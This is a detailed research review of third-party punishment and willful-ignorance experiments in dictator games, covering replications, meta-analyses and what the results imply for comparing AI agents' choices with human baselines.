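Across all conditions, observers spent 2.08 cents punishing selfish dictators and 0.21 cents punishing fair ones, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. This conceptually replicates the difference found in the original dictator experiment, with almost 15 times as many observers. The difference also doesn't depend on the features that Jordan and colleagues varied. Observers who were as rich as the selfish dictator and were reacting to a real decision still paid to punish him.

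Neither change significantly affected spending. The smaller endowment raised it by an estimated 0.5 cents, and reacting to an actual choice lowered it by 0.15 cents. In a second experiment, Jordan and colleagues again varied the endowments and let dictators give 0 to 50 out of 100 cents in steps of 10, as in Zurich. They concluded that third-party punishment is not an artefact of envy or of the strategy method.

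The estimates are less precise than this conclusion suggests. The p-values in the first experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 1.4 cents for the effect of the endowment and −1.1 to 0.8 cents for the effect of the procedure. Observers with 25 cents spent 2.3 cents punishing selfish dictators, so envy could still account for more than half of that. The experiment rules out that envy or the strategy method explains all the punishment, but either could still explain a good part of it.

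The measurements of emotion strengthen the case against envy as a motive for punishment. Observers with less money reported more envy, as expected, but the difference in money did not clearly affect their decisions. In the Miami experiment, Pedersen and colleagues gave 45 extra witnesses $9, as much as the unfair dictator had. These witnesses reported less envy than those with $5 but did not punish significantly more or less.

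Jordan and colleagues also found that angrier observers spent more on punishment. With other emotions held constant, each extra point on a seven-point anger scale was associated with 0.8 cents more punishment, while more envious observers spent slightly less. However, observers rated their feelings after deciding how much to spend. Some may have reported anger to justify a punishment they had just imposed, so the correlation can't show that anger caused the punishment.

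Two of the objections from Miami remain. Observers could still only punish or do nothing, so the task may have suggested punishing. They may also have expected the other players to notice the deduction. Only 95 of the 258 observers who judged a selfish dictator were fairly confident that they were playing with real people. The procedure made no difference among these 95 either, but the estimate for so few people is even less precise.

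### When observers have other choices

Both experiments included observers who responded to an actual choice and had as much money as the selfish dictator. These observers punished in the online experiment, but in Miami they had no statistically significant effect on the dictator's money. This may be because the students in Miami could also give the dictator money and had a second round of their own to play. Similarly, dictators' giving changes when they also have the option to take money.

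Mitsuishi and Kawamura (2025) let observers avoid the situation. Many did, and punishment became less frequent. The standard game requires every observer to respond to an unfair split. Outside the laboratory, a witness can often walk away, and someone who would punish if forced to decide may prefer to avoid the situation. The punishment rate in the standard game therefore measures how people respond when faced with unfairness, not how often they get involved when they can avoid it.

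Observers may also want to help the victim instead of harming the offender. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* covers 24 studies with 21,296 participants, in settings ranging from economic games to injustice at work. Participants thought better of, and preferred as partners, those who compensated victims over those who punished offenders. Even participants who preferred to punish wanted partners who compensated.

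This is a problem for the idea that observers punish mainly to make a good impression, at least when they could compensate the victim instead. In the standard game they can't, so punishing is the only way to show disapproval. The reputation studies don't show how many punishers would switch to compensation if they could. A researcher who lets an AI agent compensate the victim should not compare its punishment rate with that of people who didn't have that option.

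In most experiments, the observer also knows exactly how much money the dictator had, how much he gave and that he chose the amount freely. Real witnesses often have incomplete or contradictory information. Toribio-Flórez and colleagues have identified ambiguity about the violation as a limit on third-party punishment, because an observer who isn't sure that anyone broke a rule has less reason to pay to enforce it.

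Suppose the observer sees that the recipient got nothing, but half of all dictators had no money to give and she can't tell which. If she punishes whenever the recipient gets nothing, and half of the dictators with money keep everything, two thirds of the people she punishes will be innocent. She may therefore refuse to punish for fear of harming an innocent person, but the data would look the same if she were indifferent. The standard game avoids this ambiguity because the dictator's decision alone determines what the recipient gets. This also makes his intention match the outcome, so the results don't show whether observers would punish a bad outcome that nobody intended, or a bad intention that did no harm.

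### Punishment outside the economic games

A standard objection to laboratory games is that people behave differently when a conflict is real. In *When and Why Do Third Parties Punish Outside of the Lab?*, Pedersen, McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) asked 1,294 people, in three samples from the United States and Japan, about conflicts they had witnessed. Witnesses' anger and readiness to step in depended on how much they valued the welfare of the people involved. When they did not value the victim's welfare, they punished in only 1% to 2% of cases. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that economic games have overestimated how willing people are to punish on behalf of strangers.

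The games and the recalled conflicts measure different things, however. An observer in Zurich risked a few francs and knew she would remain anonymous to the dictator. Someone who confronts an aggressor in the street risks an injury or a lasting feud. If people are somewhat willing to punish but less so when they have more to lose, one would expect a much lower rate of punishment in the recalled conflicts. People also forget events and may describe their own part too kindly, and studies of recalled conflicts do not assign witnesses to conflicts at random.

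Five experiments that Pedersen and colleagues published in 2018 avoid some of these problems. They used an aggression task instead of an economic game, to suggest punishment less openly. Participants who were insulted by a stranger retaliated, but those who only saw a stranger insult someone else retaliated very little, although they became somewhat angry. These results support the Miami finding with a different offence and a different punishment. They provide little evidence about how often observers would punish a selfish dictator, because the offence was an insult rather than an unfair division of money.

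Together, the results suggest that the relationship between witness and victim matters a great deal. The standard game removes that relationship by keeping everyone anonymous. This helps test whether people enforce a general rule of fairness, but makes the results a poor guide to how they behave among friends, relatives and colleagues.

### Whether the behaviour is altruistic

The argument about altruism mixes questions about sacrifice, motive and evolution. An observer who pays to punish someone for wronging a stranger, and gets nothing back, has made a sacrifice, even if she didn't act out of concern for the victim. The rate of punishment in a laboratory doesn't show whether natural selection favoured such behaviour because it benefited the group.

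Fehr and Fischbacher saw their results as an example of strong reciprocity. To rule out ordinary self-interest, they kept the game anonymous, had each person play only once and made sure that observers could not influence one another. This design rules out a calculated financial benefit, but it can't rule out a feeling that evolved because punishing usually benefited the punisher.

In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow and colleagues (2016) argue that people evolved in small groups where they met the same individuals repeatedly, so someone who mistreated another person might well mistreat them next. Punishing that person would protect the punisher by deterring future mistreatment. On this account, an observer in an anonymous game reacts to a stranger's behaviour as if she will meet the stranger again.

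If observers punish unfairness to others to protect themselves, knowing how the offender treats them personally should greatly affect their punishment, whereas it should matter little if they punish to defend a general rule. Krasnow and colleagues found that observers without this information inferred from the mistreatment of others that they would be mistreated themselves, and that this inference predicted punishment. Observers who did know how the offender treated them based their punishment on that instead.

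The Zurich data weakly suggest the opposite. In the experiment that compared observers with victims, each observer was also a different dictator's recipient and knew how much he had given her. This amount did not significantly affect how severely she punished somebody else's dictator. The finding doesn't directly contradict Krasnow and colleagues, because the observer could not infer from the amount how the dictator she could punish would have treated her.

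Researchers still disagree about the motive for third-party punishment. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) argues against Krasnow and colleagues, drawing on research with children. Until researchers agree on why people punish, a tester who finds that an AI agent punishes as often as people do can't conclude that it does so for the same reason.

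### No pooled estimate of the punishment rate

Meta-analyses of ultimatum offers and dictator gifts provide an average and some idea of how much studies differ. There appears to be no comparable estimate of how often observers punish. Shen and colleagues (2025) meta-analysed third-party intervention, but they pooled its effect on other people's behaviour rather than how often it occurred.

That effect doesn't measure how often observers punish. If an observer's presence persuaded every dictator to share equally, the effect would be very large even though nobody ever punished. There would be no effect in a group where observers punished constantly but dictators ignored them.

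The multilab replication by Lo Iacono and colleagues studied punishment within groups, so it doesn't fill the gap either. A group member who punishes someone for contributing too little has usually lost money because of that person, and may be taking revenge or trying to get larger contributions later. The replication is useful evidence about how groups sustain cooperation, but not about how uninvolved observers punish.

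Without a pooled estimate, the best available guide is a comparison of individual results.

| Evidence | Possible punishers | Share who punished |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Fischbacher, dictator game | 22 students | about 60% at each unequal split |
| Fehr and Fischbacher, cooperation game | 24 students | 46% if the partner had cooperated |
| Field experiments by Henrich's team | people in societies on several continents | two thirds if the dictator gave nothing, with a range from 28% to over 90% |
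| Japanese sample | 421 people | 45% at least once |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 2013 | 65 students | 17% after the dictator took $4 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 2020 | witnesses of real conflicts | 1–2% if they did not value the victim's welfare |

The first four rows come from economic games with third-party punishment, and most of their figures are close to the 50% to 60% that researchers often cite. But even in similar games, the rate in one society can be three times the rate in another. The last two rows show that the rate can be much lower with a different design or in ordinary life. Averaging all six figures would be meaningless, because the people in them had different choices and made different sacrifices to punish.

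The share of observers who punish also does not show how severely they punish. In Zurich, about as many observers punished a transfer of 40 as a transfer of 0, but by the fitted line they spent more than five times as much punishing a transfer of 0. A usable baseline therefore has to include the amount spent at each transfer as well as the share of people who spent anything. It also has to come from people who faced the same price, spending limit and alternatives as the agent being tested.

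## Choosing not to know: the hidden-information dictator game since 2007

The hidden-information game tests whether dictators still share when they can choose not to see what the recipient would be paid. In most studies since 2007, people have shared less when they had this choice. The size of the drop varies greatly between studies, and only some of the people who avoid the information seem to want an excuse not to share.

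### The 2007 result

The dictator gets $6 from option A and $5 from option B. If the two players' interests conflict, the recipient gets $1 from A and $5 from B, and if their interests agree, those two amounts are swapped. Dana, Weber and Kuang showed 19 dictators all the payments in the conflict state. Another 32 played with the recipient's payments hidden behind the button. The numbers below follow from the percentages that Larson and Capra give for the original study.

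| Condition | Dictators | Chose A |
|---|---|---|
| All payments shown, interests conflict | 19 | 5 (26%) |
| Payments hidden, interests conflict | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| – clicked | 8 | 2 |
| – did not click | 8 | 8 |
| Payments hidden, interests agree | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| – clicked | 10 | 9 |
| – did not click | 6 | 4 |

The main result compares the first two rows. Hiding the payments raised the share of selfish choices by 36 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

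√(0.26 × 0.74 / 19 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 16) ≈ 0.16,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 67 points. The experiment was therefore good evidence that the effect exists but hardly any evidence about its size. The share who didn't click, 14 of 32 or 44%, is also uncertain, with an interval from about 27% to 61%.

A few choices look like mistakes. One dictator clicked, learned that A was better for both players, and chose B. Two others chose B without clicking, which cost them a dollar and did not raise the recipient's average payoff.

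The result is a problem for any theory in which people care only about who gets how much. Suppose a dictator values each dollar for the recipient at θ dollars of her own. When she sees that interests conflict, she chooses B if 5 + 5θ is at least 6 + θ, which means that θ is at least 1/4. When the payments are hidden, she can take A without clicking, which is worth 6 + 3θ on average. Or she can click and then choose B if interests conflict and A if they agree, which is worth

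½(5 + 5θ) + ½(6 + 5θ) = 5.5 + 5θ.

Clicking is better if θ is above 1/4, the same threshold as before. So everyone who would share when the payments are visible should also click, and hiding the payments should not change the number of selfish choices.

### Folders instead of a button

Larson and Capra suspected that the button itself might explain the result. Clicking it takes a little effort and delays the payment. The dictator can also stay ignorant by doing nothing, and people tend to judge a harmful omission less severely than a harmful act.

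They therefore replaced the computer with two paper folders, labelled to show which one revealed the other player's payments and which did not. Every dictator had to open one, so finding out took the same time and effort as not finding out. Dictators also took their own money from an envelope and dropped the rest into a box, so even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what.

Two of nine dictators chose selfishly when they saw all the payments, compared with seven of nine when the payments were hidden and interests conflicted. These group sizes follow from the percentages and the total of 54 participants. Just over half of the dictators who could avoid the information did so. The reported p-value of 0.028 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same numbers gives 0.057. This is weak evidence on its own, but combined with the original study, the totals are 7 of 28 selfish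 choices under full information and 17 of 25 under hidden information.

The experiment makes it unlikely that people avoided the information only to save a click or only to look better to the experimenter, because some still avoided it when ignorance took just as much effort and when the experimenter couldn't see them. But with so few dictators, either motive could still account for part of the effect.

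### The large replication in Pittsburgh

In the replication by Ahumada and colleagues, 17% of participants chose selfishly under full information, compared with 55% when the payments were hidden and interests conflicted. The experimenters randomly assigned each person's hidden state, so if about half of the 213 participants faced a conflict, the 95% interval for the 38-point gap is roughly 27 to 48 points, about a third as wide as the original interval.

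They also repeatedly drew samples of the original study's size from their own data, with 19 choices made under full information and 16 under hidden information, and the p-value averaged 0.08. If the true rates are 17% and 55%, a study that small has about a two in three chance of a significant result. Dana, Weber and Kuang were slightly lucky to get one, but their estimate doesn't seem to have been inflated.

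The agreement is more impressive because the replication changed the recipient to a children's hospital and had each person decide in both conditions. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that selfish choices could have been rarer because taking $4 from the hospital may feel worse than taking it from a fellow student. The payment rule may also have contributed, because the experimenters carried out one decision for each of only two randomly chosen participants per session, so a generous choice cost very little on average.

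The replication took place in 2018–2019, with undergraduates, at the Pittsburgh Experimental Economics Laboratory, which Dana, Weber and Kuang had thanked for the use of its resources in the original study. This shared laboratory makes the two studies less independent. The replication is therefore good evidence that the effect has lasted and survives a change of recipient, but weaker evidence that it would be as large elsewhere.

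Ahumada and colleagues followed the design of an earlier study by Exley and compared the results. They classified as excuse-seeking anyone who chose selfishly only when there was moral wiggle room. In Exley's data, 20 of 99 people (20%) were excuse-seekers, compared with 36 of 66 (55%) and 13 of 35 (37%) in Ahumada and colleagues' two groups. This suggests that the share of excuse-seekers might vary between groups even when the payoffs are the same.

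### The average across many versions

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is the first meta-analysis of willful ignorance, covering 56 treatment effects and 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when the experimenters provided it. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu reports that 55% chose altruistically when they saw the consequences and 39% when they could avoid seeing them.

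An early version of the meta-analysis, *Willful Ignorance*, included only studies with a choice that affected both the participant and someone else, whose interests conflicted in one state and aligned in another. Each study also had to compare people who received full information with people who could decline it. The team found 3,255 records, asked researchers for unpublished work, and kept 34 papers.

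In these preliminary data, 38% of participants avoided the information, with a confidence interval of about 31% to 44%. The odds of an altruistic choice under hidden information were 0.41 times the odds under full information. The abstract misstates this as altruistic choices being only 41% as common. If 55% of people share when informed, the odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 0.41 gives odds of 0.50, so 33% would share under hidden information, a fall of 22 points. The abstract's wording would imply a fall to 23%.

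The preliminary analysis found large differences between studies that it could not explain by country, the use of students or whether a study had been published. But the test for publication could have missed a difference almost as large as the average effect. Published and unpublished studies differed by 0.32 in log odds, with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, and the average effect was 0.89 on the same scale.

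Publication bias should matter less for the share of people who avoid the information, because this share is a single rate rather than a difference between conditions. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collected it from 14 of the articles in the meta-analysis that used the 2007 game. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the share in the original experiment. But the share in individual articles ranged from 16% to 73%. With an average of 238 participants per article, chance would rarely move a result by more than six or seven points, so most of this range must reflect real differences. The 45% figure is therefore a poor prediction for a new study, although it summarizes past studies well.

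### Why the effect can be 36, 38 or 16 points

All three figures measure practically the same thing, because when people have only two options, a rise in selfish choices is also a fall in altruistic ones. None of them measures the share of people who avoid the information, which can be large even if avoidance changes few decisions.

A simple calculation explains much of the difference in size. Let a be the share of people who choose altruistically when they see all the payments, and i the share who don't look when they have the choice. Suppose that not looking is unrelated to generosity, that everyone who doesn't look takes the larger payment, and that everyone who looks chooses as they would have under full information. Hiding the payments then lowers the share of altruistic choices by a × i.

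The table compares this prediction with the results. Its last row comes from an online experiment in which the recipient was a charity (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026, *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*).

| Study | Altruistic when informed (a) | Did not look (i) | Predicted fall (points) | Observed fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
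| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 50% | 37 | 36 |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 44% | 35 | 56 |
| Vu and colleagues | 55% | 40% | 22 | 16 |
| tho Pesch and colleagues | 77% | 23% | 17 | 12 |

(For the two small studies, i is the share among dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's.)

The original estimate is about 20 points larger than the meta-analytic average. About 15 of these points come from the original study's higher a and i. In the typical later study, fewer people chose altruistically even when informed, so fewer could become selfish when the information was hidden. The remaining points arise because, in the pooled data, people who would have been selfish anyway avoided the information more often than others, and ignorance did not change their choices. This calculation is approximate because it treats averages as if they came from one study.

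The type of recipient and the repeated decisions can't explain the differences by themselves. Ahumada and colleagues and tho Pesch and colleagues both used charities and had each person decide with and without the button, but one team found an effect of 38 points and the other 12. Their samples and procedures differed in other ways. The online participants made their decisions in four sessions over ten days and avoided the information less often in the later sessions.

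The cost of generosity is another influence. In an experiment on climate protection, *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* reports more selfish choices when the harm to others was hidden, and the difference seemed larger when the amounts at stake differed less. This fits the calculation, because more people are generous when generosity costs less, so hidden information can deter more of them. But Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when fairness costs less, which would tend to reduce the difference.

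The 16-point average lies inside the original interval of 5 to 67 points, and the one large replication with the same payoffs produced an effect of the original size. The average also combines many versions of the game, some of which experimenters designed to test what would weaken the effect. It therefore doesn't show that the original effect was false or more than twice too large. But the average lies well outside the interval from Pittsburgh, so chance alone can't explain why the effect in that study was so much larger.

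The average does show that 36 points is a poor forecast for a new version. A team that expected selfish choices to rise from 26% to 63% would recruit about 25 people per condition for an 80% chance of a significant result. If altruistic choices actually fall from 55% to 39%, the team would need about 150 per condition, and twice as many in the hidden condition if only half the people in it face a conflict.

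Some of the larger effects may also have been published because they were significant. But tho Pesch and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and tested 878 people, and their 12-point effect is not far below the average. Researchers have also published at least some null results. Grossman and Hua list studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants, some about donations and some in which the players had to trust each other.

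### The default and the layout of the screen

In the 2007 game, a dictator who did nothing remained ignorant. Grossman (2014) varied this default. Grossman and Hua report that ignorance was most common when dictators had to click to learn the payments, much less common when they had to choose whether to know, and least common when they saw the payments unless they declined. Moyal and Schurr also found strong default effects.

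This seems to conflict with Larson and Capra, whose participants had to choose actively and still avoided the information about half the time. But fewer than 20 people faced that choice, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. Their experiment shows that some people avoid the information even when they have to choose to, but it is too small to rule out an effect of the default.

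Smaller details can also matter. In a 2025 experiment by Grossman and colleagues, far fewer people stayed ignorant when the decisions about the information and the money appeared on separate screens instead of one. Yet in the 2014 study, the rate of staying ignorant was almost the same with a single screen as with separate screens. Grossman and colleagues also found in pilot studies that slight changes in wording could greatly change how many people looked. Hua found that people avoided the information much less when asked what they believed about others, for reasons that remain unclear.

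People look at the hidden information more often when it costs less to do so, and less often under time pressure. They also respond to what they think others do or approve of, and to the possibility that a third party will inform or punish them. But not every moral reminder has an effect. Researchers found no change in avoidance when they called the selfish option corrupt or appealed to empathy.

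A tester who gives an AI agent this game must make the same design decisions. A model that must answer "reveal" or "do not reveal" makes an active choice, so its rate of ignorance is not comparable to that of people who could stay ignorant by doing nothing.

### Excuses, indifference and inattention

Dana, Weber and Kuang thought that many dictators used ignorance to be selfish without feeling unfair. But their results would have looked the same if half the dictators had overlooked the button and taken the larger payment. Of the eight dictators who clicked the button in the conflict state, six (75%) chose B, compared with 74% of those who saw everything from the start.

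The pooled data rule out inattention as the only explanation for ignorance. Vu's SPSP summary reports that participants who looked were 7 points more likely to choose altruistically than those the experimenters had informed. If it were random who looked, the two groups should have chosen altruistically at the same rate. Vu concludes that some participants avoided the information at least partly because they needed an excuse.

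The figures can be explained without this conclusion, because selfish people have no use for the information and may not bother to get it. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 55 would share if they saw the consequences. If 17 of these 55 overlook the button and 23 of the 45 selfish people don't bother to look, 40 people stay ignorant, the number who share falls from 55 to 38, and 38 of the 60 who look (63%) share. These figures are almost identical to the pooled results, although nobody in the example wants an excuse.

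tho Pesch and colleagues object to the meta-analysis on similar grounds. A person who doesn't know the recipient's payments has no good reason to choose the smaller payment for herself. Ignorant people will therefore choose selfishly whatever made them ignorant, and their selfish choices are not evidence of a selfish motive for avoiding the information.

#### How an excuse would work

Adding shame to the earlier calculation shows the effect of excuse-seeking. Suppose a dictator feels shame worth s dollars if she takes the $6 knowing that it hurts the recipient, but none if she takes it in ignorance. When she can see the payments, she shares if 4θ + s is at least 1. When they are hidden, she still prefers not to look if θ is below 1/4. If s is 0.6, people with θ between 0.10 and 0.25 share when they know the consequences but avoid finding them out. Those above 0.25 look and share. Those below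 0.10 are selfish in both conditions and also prefer not to look, since looking might make them ashamed.

Grossman and van der Weele (2017) used the game to test self-signalling, the idea that people judge what kind of person they are by their own choices. They found that people who are neither firmly generous nor firmly selfish are the most likely to take advantage of ignorance, as the theory predicts. Using a standard measure of how much people care about others' outcomes, tho Pesch and colleagues also found that people who shared only when informed scored lower than those who always shared and higher than those who never did.

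Grossman and Hua also report, from the studies by Grossman and by Grossman and van der Weele, that when ignorance is the default but would not excuse a selfish choice, people readily choose to find out. People who stayed ignorant only because they were lazy or distracted should leave the button alone in that case too.

Ignorance may also serve as an excuse to others, since Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) found that it can protect people from blame. But dictators in Larson and Capra's experiment avoided the information even though the experimenters could not identify them, so wanting to deceive others is unlikely to be the only motive.

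#### Avoidance when nothing can be gained

Exley and Kessler (2023) tested whether people avoid information when they have no selfish reason to do so, for instance when they divide money between other parties. They did. tho Pesch and colleagues extended this test by having the same people decide in three situations:

- In the self–other situation, people divided money between themselves and a charity, as in the usual game.
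- In the other–other situation, they divided money between two charities, and chose between a fair split and one that gave more in total.
- In the no-tradeoff situation, one charity's donation was fixed and the other's was simply higher under one option.

In each situation, they decided once with all the payments visible and once with some hidden behind a button. The last column of the table shows how much their choices shifted between the two conditions towards the selfish option, the larger total or the worse option, respectively.

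| Situation | Did not look | Change in choices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Self–other | 22.5% | 12.1 |
| Other–other | 20.4% | 12.5 |
| No tradeoff | 13.5% | 5.7 |

People who divided money between charities avoided the information nearly as often as those whose own money was at stake, and it changed their choices just as much. They couldn't have been looking for an excuse to keep money. Some may dislike having to weigh one good against another, which tho Pesch and colleagues call tradeoff aversion. One of Larson and Capra's recipients similarly guessed that dictators chose not to look because "the decision will then be easier".

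In the no-tradeoff situation, people had nothing to weigh, so those who didn't look were most likely not paying attention. If 13.5% of people chose blindly between the two options, about half of them, or 6.7% of the total, would pick the worse one, which is close to the observed change of 5.7 points.

How much ignorance is attributed to excuse-seeking depends on the method. Subtracting the rate of ignorance in the other–other version from the rate in the self–other version leaves 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of all ignorance in the usual game. Tho Pesch and colleagues attribute this method to Exley and Kessler and argue that it gives too low a figure. In the subtraction, people who avoided the information only when choosing between charities offset people who avoided it only when their own money was at stake.

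Following individuals across the situations gives a higher estimate. People who avoided the information only when their own money was at stake made 41% of the ignorant choices in the usual game. Another 33% came from people who avoided it in all three situations, and 19% from people who avoided it in both situations that involved a tradeoff. About half of the people in the first group also shared when the payments were visible but not when they were hidden, as the excuse account predicts. Counting only these people, 21% of ignorant choices were consistent with excuse-seeking.

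These percentages are rough, partly because each person made only one decision per condition and people sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. In the whole sample, 17% shared when informed but not when the payments were hidden, and 3% did the opposite. Random changes between two equivalent choices would be equally common in both directions, so about 3 of the 17 points may be noise. The estimate for inattention may be too low, because everyone faced the hidden no-tradeoff choice in the last session, when people avoided information less. Less generous and less conscientious people also dropped out more often, which could have lowered the estimates for both excuse-seeking and inattention.

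The strict definition may also miss some excuses. Most of the others who avoided the information only when their own money was at stake (43% of the group) were selfish in both conditions. Their behaviour alone doesn't show whether the information was irrelevant to them or they wanted to avoid feeling bad about a choice they were going to make anyway.

#### Evidence from canteens

Researchers can tell indifference from excuse-seeking by giving people the information they avoided. Indifferent people should ignore it, and inattentive people should react about as much as anyone else. People who avoided it because it would have put pressure on them should react strongly.

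*Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, by Epperson and Gerster, tested how people respond to information about how farm animals live. Willful ignorance increased consumption of intensively farmed meat, both in the laboratory and in university canteens. People who preferred to avoid the information reacted particularly strongly when they received it, which indifference or inattention can't easily explain. Their reaction disappeared within two weeks, though, and it doesn't settle whether they had wanted an excuse or just wanted to avoid distressing facts.

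Findings on meat also vary. According to Grossman and Hua, a 2025 study by Droz and colleagues of whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms had mixed results, and its conclusions depended on details of the design.

People sometimes even use ignorance to be more generous. In experiments by Kandul and Ritov and by Moradi, some participants avoided learning their own payments, apparently so that the prospect of more money would not tempt them away from a kind choice. Grossman and Hua describe this behaviour as rare and easily disrupted by small changes in the game. The behaviour is a further reason not to infer selfishness when a person or an AI agent does not press the button.

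## Other excuses for selfish choices: deniability, exit, risk and beliefs

A dictator can find an excuse for selfishness even when she knows what the recipient will get. She may share the decision with someone else, let the recipient think that chance decided, or leave before the recipient hears about the game. She may also object that a donation is too risky, or convince herself that the other player has behaved badly. Researchers have tested all these excuses, but they have replicated the experiments less often than the hidden-information game, and several replications found smaller effects.

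### Two dictators and a timer

Dana, Weber and Kuang tested two further excuses in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. In one treatment, two dictators chose at the same time, and the selfish outcome happened only if both chose it. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) compares this to two people who each order vanilla when ordering alone, but both ask for chocolate when they can get it only if both ask for it. Perhaps they wanted the "sinful" flavour all along and ordered vanilla to avoid disapproval.

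Sharing the decision should make little difference to a dictator who cares only about payments. Her choice matters only if the other dictator has chosen selfishly, and she then faces the same two outcomes for herself and the recipient as she would if she were deciding alone. However, the selfish outcome also pays the other dictator more, so some people may have chosen it partly for the other dictator's sake.

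In the other treatment, a single dictator made the ordinary choice, but if a timer ran out before she decided, the computer chose for her. A recipient who got only $1 could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen.

Both treatments produced significantly fewer generous choices than the ordinary game. Taken together, the excuses in the 2007 paper reduced the number of generous dictators by about half. All the comparisons used the same 19 dictators as the control group, so if those 19 had been unusually generous, every excuse would have seemed to work. They probably weren't, because control groups in later studies with the same payoffs were at least as generous.

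Ahumada and colleagues repeated only the hidden-information treatment, so their success provides little evidence about the other two. Other evidence supports the general idea behind the two-dictator result. The economist Ernesto Reuben describes growing evidence that people behave more selfishly together than alone, and attributes it to diffusion of responsibility, meaning people feel less bad about causing harm when others share in it. In one experiment, eight mice died if at least one member of a group agreed to the killing, and people were more willing to agree than in the baseline condition. Their beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the difference. The two-dictator game used the reverse rule, under which a single refusal prevented the harm.

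*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes a larger experiment by Ockenfels and Werner that provides the best figures on deniability. On the website of the newspaper *Die Welt*, 701 people decided how they would divide €1,000 and how they would divide €3,000. The experimenters told only some recipients how much the dictator had. A recipient who didn't know the amount and got €500 from a dictator with €3,000 might think the dictator had fairly split €1,000.

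Of the dictators with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when the recipient would not learn the total, compared with 2.6% when the recipient would. The shares who gave €500 or less were 14.8% and 10.4%, respectively. So only a few people used the chance to look fair. This small effect doesn't contradict the larger one in the timer treatment, because these dictators could give any amount and only one randomly chosen pair received money.

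### Paying to leave the game unseen

Some dictators will pay to prevent the recipient from learning that there was anything to share. In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006), students decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous person in the same room. After the dictators had written down their decisions, the experimenters unexpectedly offered them the option to take $9 and leave, in which case the other person would get nothing and never hear about the game.

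Eleven of 40 dictators accepted, although nobody who cares only about payments should. A selfish dictator can keep $10 by staying, and one who is content with $9 can give the other dollar to the recipient. Dana and colleagues repeated the game several months later and added a private version in which the recipient never learned where the money came from. A note described any gift as an additional payment for taking part in the day's research.

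| Version | Dictators | Average first gift | Left for $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 40 | $2.40 | 11 (28%) |
| Repeat | 21 | $2.67 | 9 (43%) |
| Private version | 24 | $1.79 | 1 (4%) |

In the two ordinary versions combined, 33% of dictators left, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 45%. In the private version, dictators had the same offer and the same chance to escape a difficult decision, but hardly any took it. So neither the offer itself nor a wish to avoid the decision can explain most of the exits.

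Many of those who left had not planned to be selfish. Of the 43 dictators who had first decided to give something, 17 withdrew their gift by leaving. Dana and colleagues concluded that people often give because they think the recipient expects it, and they suggested a simple formula. If a dictator gives g dollars and thinks the recipient expects e, her satisfaction is

10 − g − a × |e − g|,

where a measures how much she minds departing from the expectation. Suppose she thinks the recipient expects $5. She gives $5 if a is above 1, and nothing if it is below. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 5a to her and leaving is worth 9, so she prefers leaving to keeping everything if a is above 0.2.

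The formula explains why even someone who would give nothing might pay a dollar to leave. It also implies that anyone who gives more than $1 only to meet expectations should leave, because they would be better off with $9 in private. But 26 of the 43 givers stayed. More than half of the dictators in the private version gave something, although no recipient was expecting a gift. Both results suggest that many people also care about the recipient or about following a rule of their own.

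Several later experiments have confirmed that some people will pay a small fee to leave a dictator game. Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson asked dictators for the lowest amount they would accept to leave, and most named less than the sum they had to divide. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber let people avoid the game altogether, and many who would have shared if made to play stayed out, so the average gift in the standard game shows how much people give when they cannot leave.

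An older field experiment shows the same combination of helping and avoidance. In 1973, Gaertner had an actor with an African American accent phone white Americans, claim to have dialled the wrong number with his last coin, and ask them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

### Risk as a reason not to donate

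People can also justify keeping their money by pointing out that a donation may do no good. To test this in 2015, Exley first found the donation that each participant valued as much as receiving $10. She then measured how much participants valued a chance of that donation being made and a chance of receiving the $10.

Suppose a participant values a $20 donation to charity as much as $10 for herself, and values a 95% chance of that donation as much as a certain donation of $18, which is 90% of $20. She should then be willing to give up $9, which is 90% of $10, for that chance. If she would give up only $8, she is treating the small risk as a reason to keep money.

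Exley also tested the reverse case, in which the participant has a chance of $10 and can exchange it for a guaranteed donation. Someone looking for an excuse should now play down the risk and demand a larger donation before giving up her chance. The key estimate combines the shifts from both cases. Ahumada and colleagues repeated the experiment with 56 usable participants, compared with 57 in the original.

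| Shift in value when the participant's interests conflict with the charity's (points) | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a donation, valued in own money | −9.8 (p < 0.001) | −4.7 (p = 0.031) |
| Chance of own money, valued in donations | +5.3 (p = 0.011) | +2.1 (p = 0.438) |
| Difference between the two | −15.1 (p < 0.001) | −6.8 (p = 0.081) |

The excuse based on risk to the charity replicated at about half its original size. The excuse based on the participant's own risk did not replicate, but the effect may still exist. The p-value implies a confidence interval from about −3 to 8 points, which includes both zero and the original estimate of 5.3 points.

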